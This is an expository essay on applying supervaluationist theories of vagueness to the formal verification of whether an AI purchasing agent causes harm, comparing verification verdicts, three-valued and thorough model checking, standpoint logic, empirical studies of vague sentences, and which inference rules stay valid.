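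Some model checkers for incomplete systems allow this. *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi, 2018) uses partial Kripke structures, in which each basic statement is true, false or unknown in each state. A completion replaces every "unknown" with "true" or "false", choosing separately for each state. In the paper's example, the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner hasn't decided whether it should already be drawing dust while it moves to the cleaning site. Separate choices make sense there because the designer can decide differently for each state. But if the unknown statement is "this loss is harmful", a completion can classify the same loss of 120 euros as harmful at one moment and not harmful at another.

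Supervaluationism rules this out, since a precisification settles every case of every vague term at once. Bennett likewise assumes that a speaker's thresholds stay the same across related words within a given context. But the requirement applies to the words in the specification, not to numbers in the software. If one programmer set a cut-off of 100 euros in the freezing module and another set 150 in the accounting module, the card frozen without a refund is a real fault, and the verifier should report it.

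Under a fixed definition, the same relevant facts must always get the same verdict, but equal losses can get different verdicts. If the definition takes income into account and the user lost her job in April, a loss of 120 euros may be harmless in March and harmful in May.

Modal transition systems, which are specifications with required and optional steps, can be given parameters that keep a choice fixed. Křetínský and Sickert (2013), in *On Refinements of Boolean and Parametric Modal Transition Systems*, use the example of a traffic light that can go from red to green either directly or through a phase with red and yellow together. A Boolean specification can require exactly one of these, but which one may still vary from cycle to cycle. Adding a parameter, "yellow required", fixes the choice for the whole system. They also describe a version with separate parameters for yellow after green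 and yellow after red, and show how a single shared parameter makes the two choices match. *Non-reducible Modal Transition Systems* (2023) mentions a related rule, under which an implementation that discards an optional step must discard all steps with the same label.

For harm, the parameter would be the threshold. If different teams specify the freezing and accounting modules, each specification may have its own parameter for "harmful", and a constraint must link the two before the combined system is checked.

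Sometimes a definition can change without affecting the answer. Interval Markov chains are models of random processes that give a range for each probability instead of an exact value. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (2018) compares a reading in which each state's probabilities stay fixed with one in which they may change, within their ranges, at each visit. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves that both readings give the same answer about whether the probability of reaching some state can meet a given bound.

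The same is true of the property that no loss in a run is harmful. If a checker that changes thresholds midway finds a harmful loss, it used some admissible threshold at that moment, and using that threshold for the whole run also gives a violation. Changing thresholds midway matters only for properties that connect one use of the word with another, such as the rule about freezes and refunds.

### Integrity formulas

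Program analysis already has a method for excluding impossible combinations. *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions* describes summaries of computer memory that leave some facts unknown. A complete memory state is admissible only if it satisfies an "integrity formula" *F*, which gives the conditions that any real memory must meet. For a linked list, in which each element points to the next, *F* requires that an element point to at most one other and that the label "reachable" apply to exactly those elements that the program can get to by following pointers.

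These conditions can turn an unknown answer into a definite one. For example, one summary describes all lists with at least two elements. It represents the first element separately and groups the rest together, and it marks the pointer from the first element to the rest as unknown because the first element points to only one of them. Evaluating part by part whether the first element points to anything gives "unknown". But the summary also records that the later elements are reachable, and by *F* this requires a pointer out of the first element. The answer is therefore "true" in every admissible memory state, which the theorem prover SPASS confirmed automatically, given the integrity rules as axioms.

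The same technique would work for the two thresholds. The integrity formula would be

F: 50 ≤ t ≤ 200 ∧ 150 ≤ s ≤ 400 ∧ t ≤ s

and the prover would have to show that *F* implies the refund property for every loss.

SPASS can't fully express "reachable by following pointers", so the researchers gave it weaker axioms in their experiments. These axioms allowed some impossible memory states, so SPASS could fail to prove true statements, but everything it did prove was true of all real memory states. Similarly, leaving out a correct constraint on harm can produce false counterexamples but never a false certificate. Adding an incorrect constraint, however, can make the admissible set too small.

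The analogy with linked lists is limited because constraints on "harmful" rest on judgements about meaning. The rules for linked lists follow from how the programming language works, so programmers have little reason to argue about them.

### Standpoint logic

Standpoint logic can state constraints and disagreements in the same language. Bennett introduced a standpoint as a complete assignment of thresholds to the vague words of a language. In the later version that Bennett and Gomez Alvarez use, a standpoint is a set of precisifications that fit a point of view. The formula □ₐφ means that φ is true under every precisification in standpoint *a*, and ◇ₐφ means that it is true under at least one. The universal standpoint, written *, contains all the precisifications. The rule about serious harm then becomes

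□\* (seriously harmful → harmful)

*Standpoint Linear Temporal Logic* (Gigante, Gómez Álvarez and Lyon, 2023) adds operators for time, including G, "at every moment from now on". In its example about medical devices, Germany and Italy agree that a device counts as safe according to testing only if it never malfunctions, so this rule belongs to the universal standpoint. They disagree about overall safety, since Germany insists on testing the device itself, while Italy also accepts a device comparable to one that has passed testing. Each of these last two rules belongs to one country's standpoint, and the whole description stays consistent despite the disagreement.

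This logic does not by itself keep a definition fixed over time. Each precisification is a sequence of states, and the definition allows a statement to be true in one state and false in the next. One could add the missing requirement by letting *h* stand for "a loss of 120 euros is harmful" and asserting

□\* (G h ∨ G ¬h)

With this formula added, each precisification either always counts such a loss as harmful or never does. The formula is inferred from the definitions. A specification would need a similar formula for each relevant amount, or a richer language that can refer to the threshold directly.

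*Model Checking Linear Temporal Logic with Standpoint Modalities* (Aghamov, Baier et al., 2025) gave the first algorithm for checking whether all runs of a system satisfy a formula of this logic. Each agent has a separate model of what can happen, and agents may also differ in what they have observed. Under the original semantics, an agent knows only how many steps have passed, so its standpoint may include histories in which the loss was 20 euros rather than 120. This suits one of the paper's examples, in which political actors disagree about the effects of a policy. A harm check needs agents to evaluate the same events and disagree only about what the vague word means. The paper's "public-history" semantics, which gives every agent the full history, comes closer to this.

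### Disputed constraints

People may disagree about whether a larger loss is always at least as harmful as a smaller one. Suppose a shop charges the user 300 euros twice by mistake and reverses the extra charge after three days. Some people would call this less harmful than losing 60 euros for good, while others would point out that she might have needed the 300 euros for rent.

In Bennett's treatment of words with several relevant measures, being athletic depends on speed, agility, strength and stamina, among other things. If one person is at least as good as another on all the relevant measures, she is at least as athletic. If she is faster but has less stamina, the axioms leave the comparison open. The corresponding constraint for losses is that if a loss is harmful, then any loss that is at least as large and lasts at least as long is harmful too. This constraint is hard to object to,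 and it leaves open how losing 300 euros for three days compares with losing 60 euros permanently.

The verdict on an agent can depend on which disputed constraint we add. Suppose the double charge, a temporary loss of 300 euros, is the worst thing the agent ever does. With only the uncontroversial constraint, some admissible definitions count it as harmful and others don't, so the agent's status is indeterminate. Now add the constraint that a larger loss is always at least as harmful as a smaller one, whether or not it is recoverable. Every admissible definition counts a permanent loss of 200 euros as harmful, so the double charge must be harmful too, and the agent is refuted. If we instead add the constraint that a loss the user fully recovers is never harmful, the agent is verified.

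This is a good reason to leave disputed constraints out of the universal standpoint, and Fine's theory supports the same policy. If the meanings of "red" and "scarlet" did not already require all scarlet things to be red, adding that requirement would make the language more precise. By the same reasoning, someone who imposes a disputed constraint on "harmful" is partly deciding what the word will mean. A developer could still treat each disputed constraint as a separate standpoint, run the check under each, and publish the results side by side.

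Adding both disputed constraints would be worse. Together with the clear case of a permanent 200-euro loss, they make a recovered loss of 300 euros both harmful and harmless. No definition can satisfy all of them, so the admissible set is empty, and any statement about every member of an empty set is trivially true. Even an agent that emptied its user's bank account would count as verified. The verifier should therefore produce at least one definition that satisfies every clear case and constraint before attempting any proof.

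Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, argue in effect that no precisification of a vague term is admissible. Supervaluationists want precisifications to respect conceptual truths, such as that nothing is both red and pink. But Fodor and Lepore think that if there is no fact about whether a man with hair on one ninth of his head is bald, that is a conceptual truth too. Any precisification that makes him bald, or makes him not bald, violates it. The same objection to harm would be that every threshold misrepresents a borderline loss, such as 120 euros, by classifying it as harmful or not harmful.

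Fine requires precisifications to preserve existing truth values but allows them to assign one where there was none. Fodor and Lepore object that this ignores part of a vague word's meaning. Standpoint logic suggests a way to keep that part. The formula ◇\**h* ∧ ◇\*¬*h* is true when some precisifications count a loss of 120 euros as harmful and others don't. Each precisification still gives the loss a definite status, but the formula is true of the set as a whole, and an engineer can require the set to satisfy it. Whether this is enough depends on whether being borderline is a fact about the range of acceptable precisifications, which is how the formula represents it, or something that each precisification has to reproduce.

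## Verified, refuted and indeterminate

A verifier that uses one sharp definition of harm returns a proof or a counterexample. With a set of definitions, a third result is possible, because the system may pass under some and fail under others. As before, *P* is the admissible set, *R* is the set of runs in the model, and *H*(*p*, *r*) means that run *r* is harmful under precisification *p*.

| Verdict | Condition | Example: worst loss of the agent |
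|---|---|---|
| Verified | ∀*p* ∈ *P* ∀*r* ∈ *R* : ¬*H*(*p*, *r*) | 30 euros |
| Refuted | ∀*p* ∈ *P* ∃*r* ∈ *R* : *H*(*p*, *r*) | 250 euros |
| Indeterminate | some *p* ∈ *P* has no harmful run, and another has at least one | 120 euros |

In the examples, the admissible thresholds run from 50 to 200 euros in one-cent steps. An agent that never loses more than 30 euros passes at all 15,001 thresholds, and an agent that can lose 250 euros fails at all of them. The agent with a worst loss of 120 euros fails at the 7,001 thresholds up to 120 euros and passes at the other 8,000.

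Two ordinary checks determine the verdict for any agent of this kind. The agent is verified if it passes at 50 euros, refuted if it fails at 200 euros, and indeterminate if it fails at 50 but passes at 200. An engineer can demonstrate an indeterminate verdict with a run that is harmful under one admissible definition and a proof that no run is harmful under another.

### Timeouts and missing facts

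An indeterminate verdict is different from a failure to reach a verdict. If the verifier runs out of memory while checking the 50-euro threshold, we still don't know whether the agent passes at that threshold, and a larger computer might settle it. The verdict on the agent that loses 120 euros is indeterminate even though the verifier has finished checking that agent, so more computing power can't change it.

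Missing facts about the system are a different obstacle. Suppose the model doesn't record whether the card issuer limits each payment. The agent's worst loss is 30 euros with a limit and 250 euros without one. The agent is verified if there is a limit and refuted if there isn't, and asking the card issuer will settle the question.

Some model checkers already use a third value for missing facts. *Generalized Model Checking* (Bruns and Godefroid, 2000) uses "unknown" for a property whose truth depends on information that an incomplete model lacks. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) presents supervaluation as a method for handling partial information too, so vagueness can be given the same mathematical form. But an engineer can look up a missing card limit, while there may be no fact to look up about whether losing 120 euros is harmful. If a tool reported "unknown" in both cases, the engineer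 couldn't tell whether more information from the bank would settle the question.

Both problems can occur together. If the worst loss is 30 euros with a limit and 120 without one, the report should state that the agent is verified if the limit exists and indeterminate if it doesn't.

### Failing every definition by different runs

A system can be refuted even though none of its runs is determinately harmful. Suppose the admissible set contains just two definitions. Definition 1 counts any loss of 150 euros or more as harmful. Definition 2 counts only unrecoverable losses of 50 euros or more. In one run, the agent loses 160 euros that the user later recovers. In another, it loses 60 euros permanently.

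| | Definition 1: any loss of at least 150 euros | Definition 2: unrecoverable loss of at least 50 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable loss of 160 euros | harmful | not harmful |
| Unrecoverable loss of 60 euros | not harmful | harmful |
| Whole system | fails | fails |

The system is refuted because it fails under both definitions, but people who hold different definitions will object to different runs. Refutation requires some run to be harmful under each definition, ∀*p* ∃*r* *H*(*p*, *r*), and the run can vary with the definition. A determinately harmful run must be harmful under every definition, ∃*r* ∀*p* *H*(*p*, *r*). A test that checked only for determinately harmful runs would therefore pass this system, although the system fails under every admissible definition.

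If an agent fails several definitions of harm that differ only in their threshold, one run is a counterexample to all of them. An agent that fails at 200 euros has a run that loses at least 200 euros, and that run is harmful at every lower threshold too. The causal and counterfactual definitions can lack a shared counterexample, because some payments can be harmful only under the causal definition and others only under the counterfactual one. An agent that makes one payment of each kind, in separate runs, could fail both definitions without any single run being harmful under both.

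A refutation that uses a different run for each definition resembles the sorites, where every threshold makes some loss the smallest harmful one, but which loss that is depends on the threshold. Critics find this odd in the sorites. The refutation is harder to dismiss, because anyone who accepts either definition can point to an actual run that violates the property.

Ordinary verification tools return one counterexample, which could mislead an auditor. If she sees only one run, she may object that the user got the money back after the loss of 160 euros, or that a loss of 60 euros is small. Each objection is reasonable, but no single definition in the set supports both. The auditor should therefore see the runs and definitions together, as in the table, with a note on whether any run is harmful under every definition. For a larger set, the tool could look for the smallest group of runs that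 includes a harmful one for each definition. This format is an inference from the order of the quantifiers, and no auditing standard prescribes it.

The table is also useful for assessing repairs. If the developer prevents the loss of 160 euros, the system passes Definition 1 but still fails Definition 2, so its status improves from refuted to indeterminate. If the auditor instead persuades everyone that Definition 1 is inadmissible, the system remains refuted, and the loss of 60 euros becomes determinately harmful.

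### Strong Kleene evaluation and thorough semantics

A simpler approach, strong Kleene evaluation, gives each borderline statement a third value, "unknown", and calculates the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. The values are ordered from false through unknown to true. An "and" statement takes the lower of its parts' values, and an "or" statement takes the higher. "Not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown as it is. List and colleagues explain that this method can start from the same values for simple statements as supervaluationism does and differ only in how it treats compound ones.

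Strong Kleene evaluation can label a refuted system "unknown", as it does for the system with two bad runs. "The 160-euro loss is harmless" and "the 60-euro loss is harmless" are both unknown. A conjunction takes the lowest value among its parts, so "both losses are harmless" is also unknown, even though it is false under both definitions. For the simple property that no run is harmful, Strong Kleene evaluation and supervaluation verify the same systems, because a conjunction is true under every definition exactly when each of its parts is.

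A theorem by Bruns and Godefroid helps to explain the error. They show that an ordinary model checker can compute the Kleene value in at most two checks, once negated statements are replaced with separate positive ones. The pessimistic check treats every unknown statement as false, and the optimistic check treats them all as true. The property is true if it passes the pessimistic check, false if it fails the optimistic check, and otherwise unknown.

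With thresholds, the pessimistic check of harmlessness is equivalent to using 50 euros and the optimistic check to using 200. With Definitions 1 and 2, the optimistic check treats both losses as harmless, although neither definition classifies both that way. The system passes this check, so the method does not return "false".

The method can also miss a true answer when a property uses a vague word more than once. Bruns and Godefroid consider a model with a single state, in which *q* is true and *p* is unknown, and the formula

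q ∧ (p ∨ ¬p)

By Kleene's rules, ¬*p* is unknown, so *p* ∨ ¬*p* and the whole formula are unknown too. But the formula is true whether *p* is true or false. A list of logical truths would not be enough to correct the answer, because the formula would be false if *q* were false and so isn't a logical truth.

Suppose a harm specification requires a refund for every harmful loss and a written notice for every other loss. The agent loses 120 euros of the user's money, which is harmful under some thresholds but not others, and provides neither a refund nor a notice. The agent has broken a rule under every threshold, because it broke the refund rule if the loss was harmful and the notice rule if it wasn't. Strong Kleene evaluation still leaves it unknown whether the agent broke any rule.

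Bruns and Godefroid propose a "thorough" semantics that avoids this problem. It considers every complete model that fills in the missing information. Write *C*(*M*, *s*) for the completions of state *s* in the partial model *M*. Then a formula φ is

- true if it holds in every member of *C*(*M*, *s*)
- false if it fails in every member of *C*(*M*, *s*)
- unknown if it holds in some members and fails in others.

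These conditions match the three verdicts, with completions in place of precisifications. The thorough check is generally more expensive than Kleene's method.

*Thorough Checking Revisited* (Nejati, Gheorghiu and Chechik, 2006) gives an example of a property that can fail for different reasons. A program sets *x* and *y* to 1, then changes them to *t* and *t* + 1, where *t* is unknown, and finally sets them back to 1. The property requires that *y* is always odd and that *x* stays odd until *y* becomes even. If *t* is odd, *y* becomes even and the first part fails. If *t* is even, *y* never becomes even and the second part fails. Evaluating the parts separately gives "maybe" for each and "maybe" for the whole, but thorough checking gives "false" because one part fails whatever *t* is.

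Thorough semantics still isn't enough for vague words, because a completion can fill in each unknown statement independently. One completion could count a loss of 175 euros as seriously harmful but not harmful. To find the truths that depend on penumbral constraints, the verifier has to keep only the completions that match an admissible precisification. This restriction comes from the theory of vagueness and is not part of Bruns and Godefroid's definition.

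### The dispute over truth tables

Fine argues that no table for "and" would work, whether Kleene's or another. For the blob on the border between pink and red, "pink and red" is false, but "pink and pink" is indefinite, because it means the same as "pink". Both join two indefinite parts, so any table must give them the same value and get at least one of them wrong.

"Or" has the same problem. "The blob is pink or the blob is pink" is indefinite, but "the blob is pink or the blob is red" is true if those are the only colours in the range. Fine gives a similar example for "all". Suppose several people claim a throne, and each is a borderline case of the rightful monarch. It is indefinite whether any given claimant is the rightful monarch, but "All of them are the rightful monarch" is false because there can be only one.

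Fine extends the argument to theories with more than three values, including many that use degrees of truth. Fuzzy logic, for example, gives sentences degrees between 0 and 1. Łukasiewicz's version calculates "and" as max(0, *x* + *y* − 1). If "pink" and "red" each apply to the blob to degree 0.5, then "pink and red" correctly gets 0, but "pink and pink" wrongly gets 0 too. In *Undead argument*, Smith (2017) defends fuzzy theories against such objections and complains that they keep returning after several rebuttals. Still, a specification has to distinguish "harmful and seriously harmful" from "harmful and harmless", even when their parts have the same values.

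Fine's comparison with possibility makes the failure of truth tables less surprising. A contingent sentence is one that could be true or false. "It is raining" and "it is windy" are both contingent, and so is their conjunction. "It is raining" and "it is not raining" are also both contingent, but their conjunction is impossible. So whether a conjunction is contingent doesn't depend only on whether its parts are. Indefiniteness works in much the same way, because a sentence is indefinite when its truth value varies across precisifications.

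Under supervaluationism, "this loss is harmful or it is not harmful" is true for a loss of 120 euros, even though neither part is true. List and colleagues describe the objection that a disjunction shouldn't be true when both of its parts lack a truth value. On Strong Kleene evaluation, the whole sentence also lacks a truth value, which many people may find more natural.

Fine replies that the objection confuses two kinds of truth. Under any one precisification, every sentence is true or false, and a true disjunction has a true part. If truth means truth under all precisifications, a sentence can be neither true nor false, and a disjunction can be true because different parts are true under different precisifications. He compares this to an ambiguous sentence. Suppose John went only to a river bank. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial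 institution, but neither half is true in both senses.

Fine concedes that the law of excluded middle is counterintuitive for vague sentences. He thinks that abandoning it creates worse problems, partly because we can't tell by intuition which other laws to abandon along with it. For example, we would have to give up either "if A, then A" or the usual definition of "if" in terms of "or" and "not".

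The reply works well for verification, where "true" can be explicitly defined as "true under every admissible definition". But because "the agent is harmless or it is not" is true of every agent, readers of a certificate could wrongly conclude that every agent is either verified or refuted. The agent with a worst loss of 120 euros is neither verified nor refuted.

List and colleagues also offer a more general defence. They treat each precisification as a judge and ask how to combine the judges' opinions into one overall assignment of truth values. They prove that supervaluationism is the only method that meets five conditions:

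1. It works for every possible pattern of classical opinions.
2. Whatever follows logically from true sentences is also true.
3. If the judges agree about every sentence, their shared opinion stands.
4. The overall value of a sentence depends only on each judge's opinion of that sentence.
5. Every judge can make a difference in some situation.

Strong Kleene evaluation violates the fourth condition. It can return "unknown" even when all the judges agree that a rule was broken, because they disagree about which one. Someone who thinks that the value of a sentence must come from the values of its parts will reject the condition. But it seems right for a certificate, because the auditor wants to know whether the system passes under each definition.

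The same framework shows why the third verdict is hard to eliminate. If every sentence must be either true or false, no method meets all the other conditions. Dropping the fifth condition makes it possible to meet the rest, but then, with a finite number of judges, one of them decides everything. For harm, this means choosing a single definition and ignoring the others. List and colleagues connect this result with epistemicism, on which one precisification is correct even if nobody knows which. The theorem assumes that the judges can disagree in any pattern, so more options remain when they differ only about one threshold.

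### Subvaluationism

Subvaluationism uses the same precisifications as supervaluationism, but counts a sentence as true if even one admissible precisification makes it true, and as false if even one makes it false. Borderline sentences are therefore both true and false. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, illustrate both theories by giving "tall" three possible cut-offs, at 177, 180 and 182 centimetres. A person of 179 centimetres is tall under the first cut-off but not under the other two, so "She is tall" is neither true nor false for the supervaluationist and both for the subvaluationist.

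On this view, the agent with a worst loss of 120 euros is harmless, and it is also not harmless. A certificate that reported only the first of these truths would be badly misleading. The corresponding test would be

∃p ∈ P ∀r ∈ R : ¬H(p, r)

The agent that always loses 199 euros would pass this subvaluationist test, and it also passes the test that requires only that no run be determinately harmful. The subvaluationist test is still stricter, because a single definition has to make all the runs harmless. The system with a recoverable loss of 160 euros and an unrecoverable loss of 60 euros fails it.

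The dispute between the two theories need not affect the verdicts. Fine suggests that it may be purely verbal, because what one side calls "true" the other can call "true and not false". A subvaluationist can describe a verified system as harmless and not harmful, a refuted system as harmful and not harmless, and an indeterminate system as both harmless and harmful. Fine still prefers the version with truth-value gaps, because its notion of truth fits better with what we ordinarily assert and verify.

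Supervaluationists don't have to accept truth-value gaps. Roberts argues in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps* that truth under every precisification can be enough for truth without being required for it. Borderline sentences could then be true or false. The verification condition is compatible with this view because it depends only on what holds under each precisification.

### How people judge vague sentences

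Experiments can test whether ordinary speakers reason in any of these ways. Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, recruited 295 people online and excluded 13 for unusable answers. Each participant saw measurements for eight items, such as the heights of eight students, and used sliders to rate how well a word like "tall" applied to each. They then rated four sentences about the items, such as "All of the students who drink coffee are tall". Across participants, the study covered twelve adjectives and seven sentence forms, including "some", "all", "none" and lists of two or three items.

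The researchers used each person's ratings of the items to predict that person's ratings of the sentences. They compared three versions of fuzzy logic, which calculate "and" differently. If one student is tall to degree 0.8 and another to degree 0.6, "both are tall" gets 0.6 in Gödel logic, which takes the minimum, 0.48 in product logic and 0.4 in Łukasiewicz logic. On the borderline cases, Gödel logic predicted the sentence ratings best. For some sentence forms, the other two did worse than predicting 0.5 every time.

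This result doesn't favour degrees of truth over a theory with one sharp, unknown threshold, because the researchers prove that both make the same predictions for these sentences. Suppose we measure how harmful a loss is by the share of thresholds it reaches. A loss of 80 euros reaches about 20 percent of the thresholds from 50 to 200 euros, and a loss of 120 reaches about 47 percent. Both losses are harmful under about 20 percent of the thresholds, the lower of the two figures, because 120 euros reaches every threshold that 80 euros reaches. The results therefore fit the idea that people apply one threshold throughout a sentence. They don't directly test standard supervaluationism, which predicts only whether a sentence is true, false or neither, as Cremers and Kalvelyte point out.

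Other sentences separate the theories. Suppose Jim is borderline tall and Tim is slightly shorter. "Tim is tall and Jim is not tall" sounds clearly false, and it is false in supervaluationism because it is false under every threshold, but Gödel logic gives it a value near 0.5. No precisification makes "Mary is tall and not tall" true, so neither supervaluationism nor subvaluationism predicts that people will accept it. Yet Cremers and Kalvelyte report that two earlier studies, one by Alxatib and Pelletier, found that people moderately accept such sentences when Mary is a borderline case. Alxatib and Pelletier respond by combining the two theories with an account of how people use language in conversation.

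The wording of a question can also create the pattern an experiment seems to find. Bonini and colleagues (1999) asked some Italian speakers for the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and others for the greatest height that makes it false. The average answers were about 180 and 164 centimetres. The researchers found similar gaps for sharp but unknown boundaries, such as the average height of Italian men aged 30, and concluded that people treat vagueness as ignorance.

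Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, object that Bonini and colleagues' question assumed a sharp boundary and was ambiguous. Bonini and colleagues asked for the smallest height, but had people fill in any height at or above which a man counts as tall. Someone who puts the boundary at 170 centimetres can truthfully answer 180, or even 500. Serchuk and colleagues gave the original questions to some students in Calgary and Toronto and a clearer version to others. The clearer version produced very different results, which did not support Bonini and colleagues' conclusion.

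The same ambiguity could distort a survey meant to identify the clear cases of harm. If people complete "a loss is harmful if it is at least ... euros" with a safely high amount, the upper end of the range rises and systems become harder to refute. If they complete "a loss is harmless if it is at most ... euros" with a safely low amount, the lower end falls and systems become harder to verify. Both errors would make more systems indeterminate, even if people's views about harm were the same.

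## Which steps of reasoning remain valid

A proof that an agent is harmless can have thousands of steps, each relying on a rule of inference. Supervaluationism leaves some sentences about harm neither true nor false, so the familiar rules may no longer be valid.

### Classical logic inside each definition

A theorem of classical logic is true however we assign truth values to its parts. Each precisification is one such assignment, so the theorem is true under all of them.

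Classically valid arguments also remain valid, as long as they have a single conclusion and the language has no word for "determinately". Williamson (2018) gives a short proof in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*. A classically valid argument preserves truth under each precisification, so if its premises are true under all of them, its conclusion is too. If an argument is classically invalid, some assignment of truth values makes its premises true and its conclusion false. An admissible set containing only that assignment is then a counterexample, so the argument is invalid under supervaluationism as well.

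An engineer can therefore use an ordinary theorem prover. She lets *t* stand for any threshold from 50 to 200 euros, reasons classically about *t*, and concludes that the result holds for every threshold in that range.

### Adding "determinately"

Let *h* be the sentence "a loss of 120 euros is harmful", and let D stand for "determinately". D*h* is true under a precisification if *h* is true under every admissible one. At *t* = 100, *h* is true but D*h* is false, because *h* is false at *t* = 150.

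With D in the language, there are two ways to define what it is for *B* to follow from *A*:

- Global consequence: if *A* is true under every precisification, then *B* is true under every precisification.
- Local consequence: under each precisification, if *A* is true, then *B* is true.

Both conditions must hold for every possible admissible set, whatever the facts are. Anything that follows locally also follows globally, but not the other way round. D*h* is a global consequence of *h*, since a loss that is harmful under every definition is determinately harmful. It isn't a local consequence, as the threshold of 100 euros shows. Many supervaluationists choose global consequence because they want valid arguments to preserve truth, which they equate with truth under every precisification.

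### Four rules that fail

Conditional proof lets us suppose *A*, derive *B*, and conclude "if *A*, then *B*". Since "determinately harmful" follows globally from "harmful", the rule would give us "if a loss is harmful, it is determinately harmful". An engineer could then argue that an alarm that sounds only for determinately harmful losses never misses a harmful one, but at *t* = 100 it misses the loss of 120 euros.

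Contraposition turns an argument from *A* to *B* into one from "not *B*" to "not *A*". Applied to the argument from "harmful" to "determinately harmful", it would take us from "not determinately harmful" to "not harmful". The agent that loses 199 euros every time anyone uses it has no determinately harmful run, so contraposition would let us call it harmless.

Reductio ad absurdum lets us deny a supposition that leads to a contradiction. "This loss is harmful but not determinately harmful" can't be true under every definition, because a loss that is harmful under every definition is determinately harmful. Under global consequence, the sentence therefore entails a contradiction. Reductio would then prove that no loss is harmful under some definitions but not others. The 120-euro loss is a counterexample, so reductio is not generally valid under global consequence.

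Argument by cases, the rule that whatever follows from *A* and also from *B* follows from "*A* or *B*", is not globally valid. "The verdict is determinate", meaning that the loss is either determinately harmful or determinately not harmful, follows globally from "the loss is harmful" and also from "the loss is not harmful". But it doesn't follow from "the loss is harmful or not harmful", which is true of every loss, including the one of 120 euros. If the rule worked, we could apply it to whole agents and prove that each one is either verified or refuted, so no agent could be indeterminate.

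Incurvati and Schlöder (2021), in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*, describe a similar failure in reasoning with "some". If a particular loss is the smallest harmful one under every definition, then it is determinately the smallest harmful one. Yet it is true that some loss is the smallest harmful one without being determinately so, because the smallest harmful loss differs with the threshold each definition sets.

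The failures all arise because supposing *h* in the middle of a proof may limit us to the thresholds at which *h* is true. The step from *h* to D*h* is safe only if *h* is true at all thresholds. Incurvati and Schlöder also show that conditional proof must fail. If the rule worked, then whenever *B* followed globally from *A*, "if *A*, then *B*" would be true under every precisification. *B* would then also follow locally from *A*, so the two kinds of consequence would be the same.

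### Combining certificates

Large systems are easier to verify in parts. Suppose a purchasing agent has a payment module and a subscription module, and each is verified as harmless against the same set of admissible definitions. Then "the payment module is harmless and the subscription module is harmless" is verified too, since both halves are true under every definition in the set.

This doesn't show that the whole agent is harmless. If one module can lose 30 euros and the other 40, each passes at every threshold from 50 euros up. But a run with both losses costs the user 70 euros, which is harmful at *t* = 50 if harm depends on the total. The engineer has to prove separately that combining harmless modules produces a harmless agent. This problem would arise even with a single sharp definition of harm.

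Unlike a verified "and" statement, a verified "or" statement need not have a verified part. Suppose again that one admissible definition counts any loss of at least 150 euros as harmful, and the other counts only unrecoverable losses of at least 50 euros. Module A can lose 160 euros recoverably, and module B can lose 60 euros permanently. Module A is harmless under the second definition and module B under the first, so "A is harmless or B is harmless" is true under both. But neither module is harmless under both definitions, so neither is verified, and a developer who wants to install the harmless one can't tell which it is.

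If the definitions of harm differ only in their threshold, then whenever "at least one of these two modules is harmless" is verified, one of the modules can be verified on its own. At least one module must be harmless at the lowest threshold, and that module is also harmless at every higher threshold.

If module A is verified against the admissible set *P*₁ and module B against a different set *P*₂, the two proofs together show only that both modules are harmless under the definitions the sets share, *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂. Suppose one vendor uses only causal definitions of harm and another uses only counterfactual ones. The sets may not overlap, and there may then be no definition under which both modules have been shown to be harmless. Combining the certificates hides this because the word "harmless" appears on both.

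The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about single sentences. In its example, the claim that a carbon copy of Teddy Roosevelt's signature either is or isn't an autograph is guaranteed to be true only if "autograph" keeps the same meaning throughout. So that certificates can be combined safely, each should list its admissible set, and the engineer should check each module against any definitions that only the other module has passed.

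### Does supervaluationism preserve classical logic?

Supervaluationists often present their theory as a way to handle vagueness without giving up classical logic. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected in 1994 that the four failures undermine this claim. The rules that fail are central to natural deduction, the kind of formal system closest to how people reason. *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* quotes his conclusion that supervaluationism invalidates "our natural mode of deductive thinking".

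Rosanna Keefe, who defended supervaluationism in her book *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), replied that the rules fail only when "determinately" or a similar expression is present, and she proposed modified rules for those cases. If *B* follows from *A*, her version of conditional proof gives "if *determinately A*, then *B*", and her version of contraposition lets us infer "not *determinately A*" from "not *B*". For harm, her conditional proof yields only "if a loss is determinately harmful, it is determinately harmful", which nobody would dispute.

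The modified rules are weak on their own. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”*, points out that we can't use them to prove "if *p*, then *p*", so an engineer who had only these rules could not prove that if a loss is harmful, then it is harmful. Keefe can answer that the classical rules still apply to sentences without "determinately", but Incurvati and Schlöder show that even the two sets of rules together leave gaps. For example, we can't use them to reverse the order of "the agent gives a refund or the loss is determinately harmful", although the reversal is obviously valid.

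Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, compares seven kinds of logical consequence and argues that the choice between them matters a lot. There are four global kinds, one local kind and two "collective" kinds, which treat the premises as one long conjunction and the conclusions as one long disjunction. The same sentences are logical truths under all seven. Conditional proof, contraposition and reductio fail under two, and argument by cases fails under three. All four rules hold under local consequence, which Varzi recommends.

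His choice still lets us express everything that global consequence can. Instead of saying that *B* follows globally from *A*, we can say that "*B* is true under every precisification" follows locally from "*A* is true under every precisification". This is a good habit for verification because it makes the engineer write down whether she is assuming that a module is harmless under the definition she is considering or that it is verified.

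In *Supervaluationism and logical revisionism*, Robert Williams objects to local consequence using a version of the sorites with many conclusions. The premises are that a loss of 1,000 euros is harmful and a loss of one cent is not. Each conclusion is that a particular loss is harmful while a loss one cent smaller is not. Under every threshold one of the conclusions is true, so the argument is locally valid. Williams holds that if an argument is valid, one cannot accept all its premises and reject all its conclusions. But a supervaluationist wants to accept these premises and reject every conclusion, since no single conclusion is true under every threshold. The objection depends on Williams's account of what validity rules out. A verifier can instead take the result to mean that each definition of "harmful" has a boundary somewhere, which is correct.

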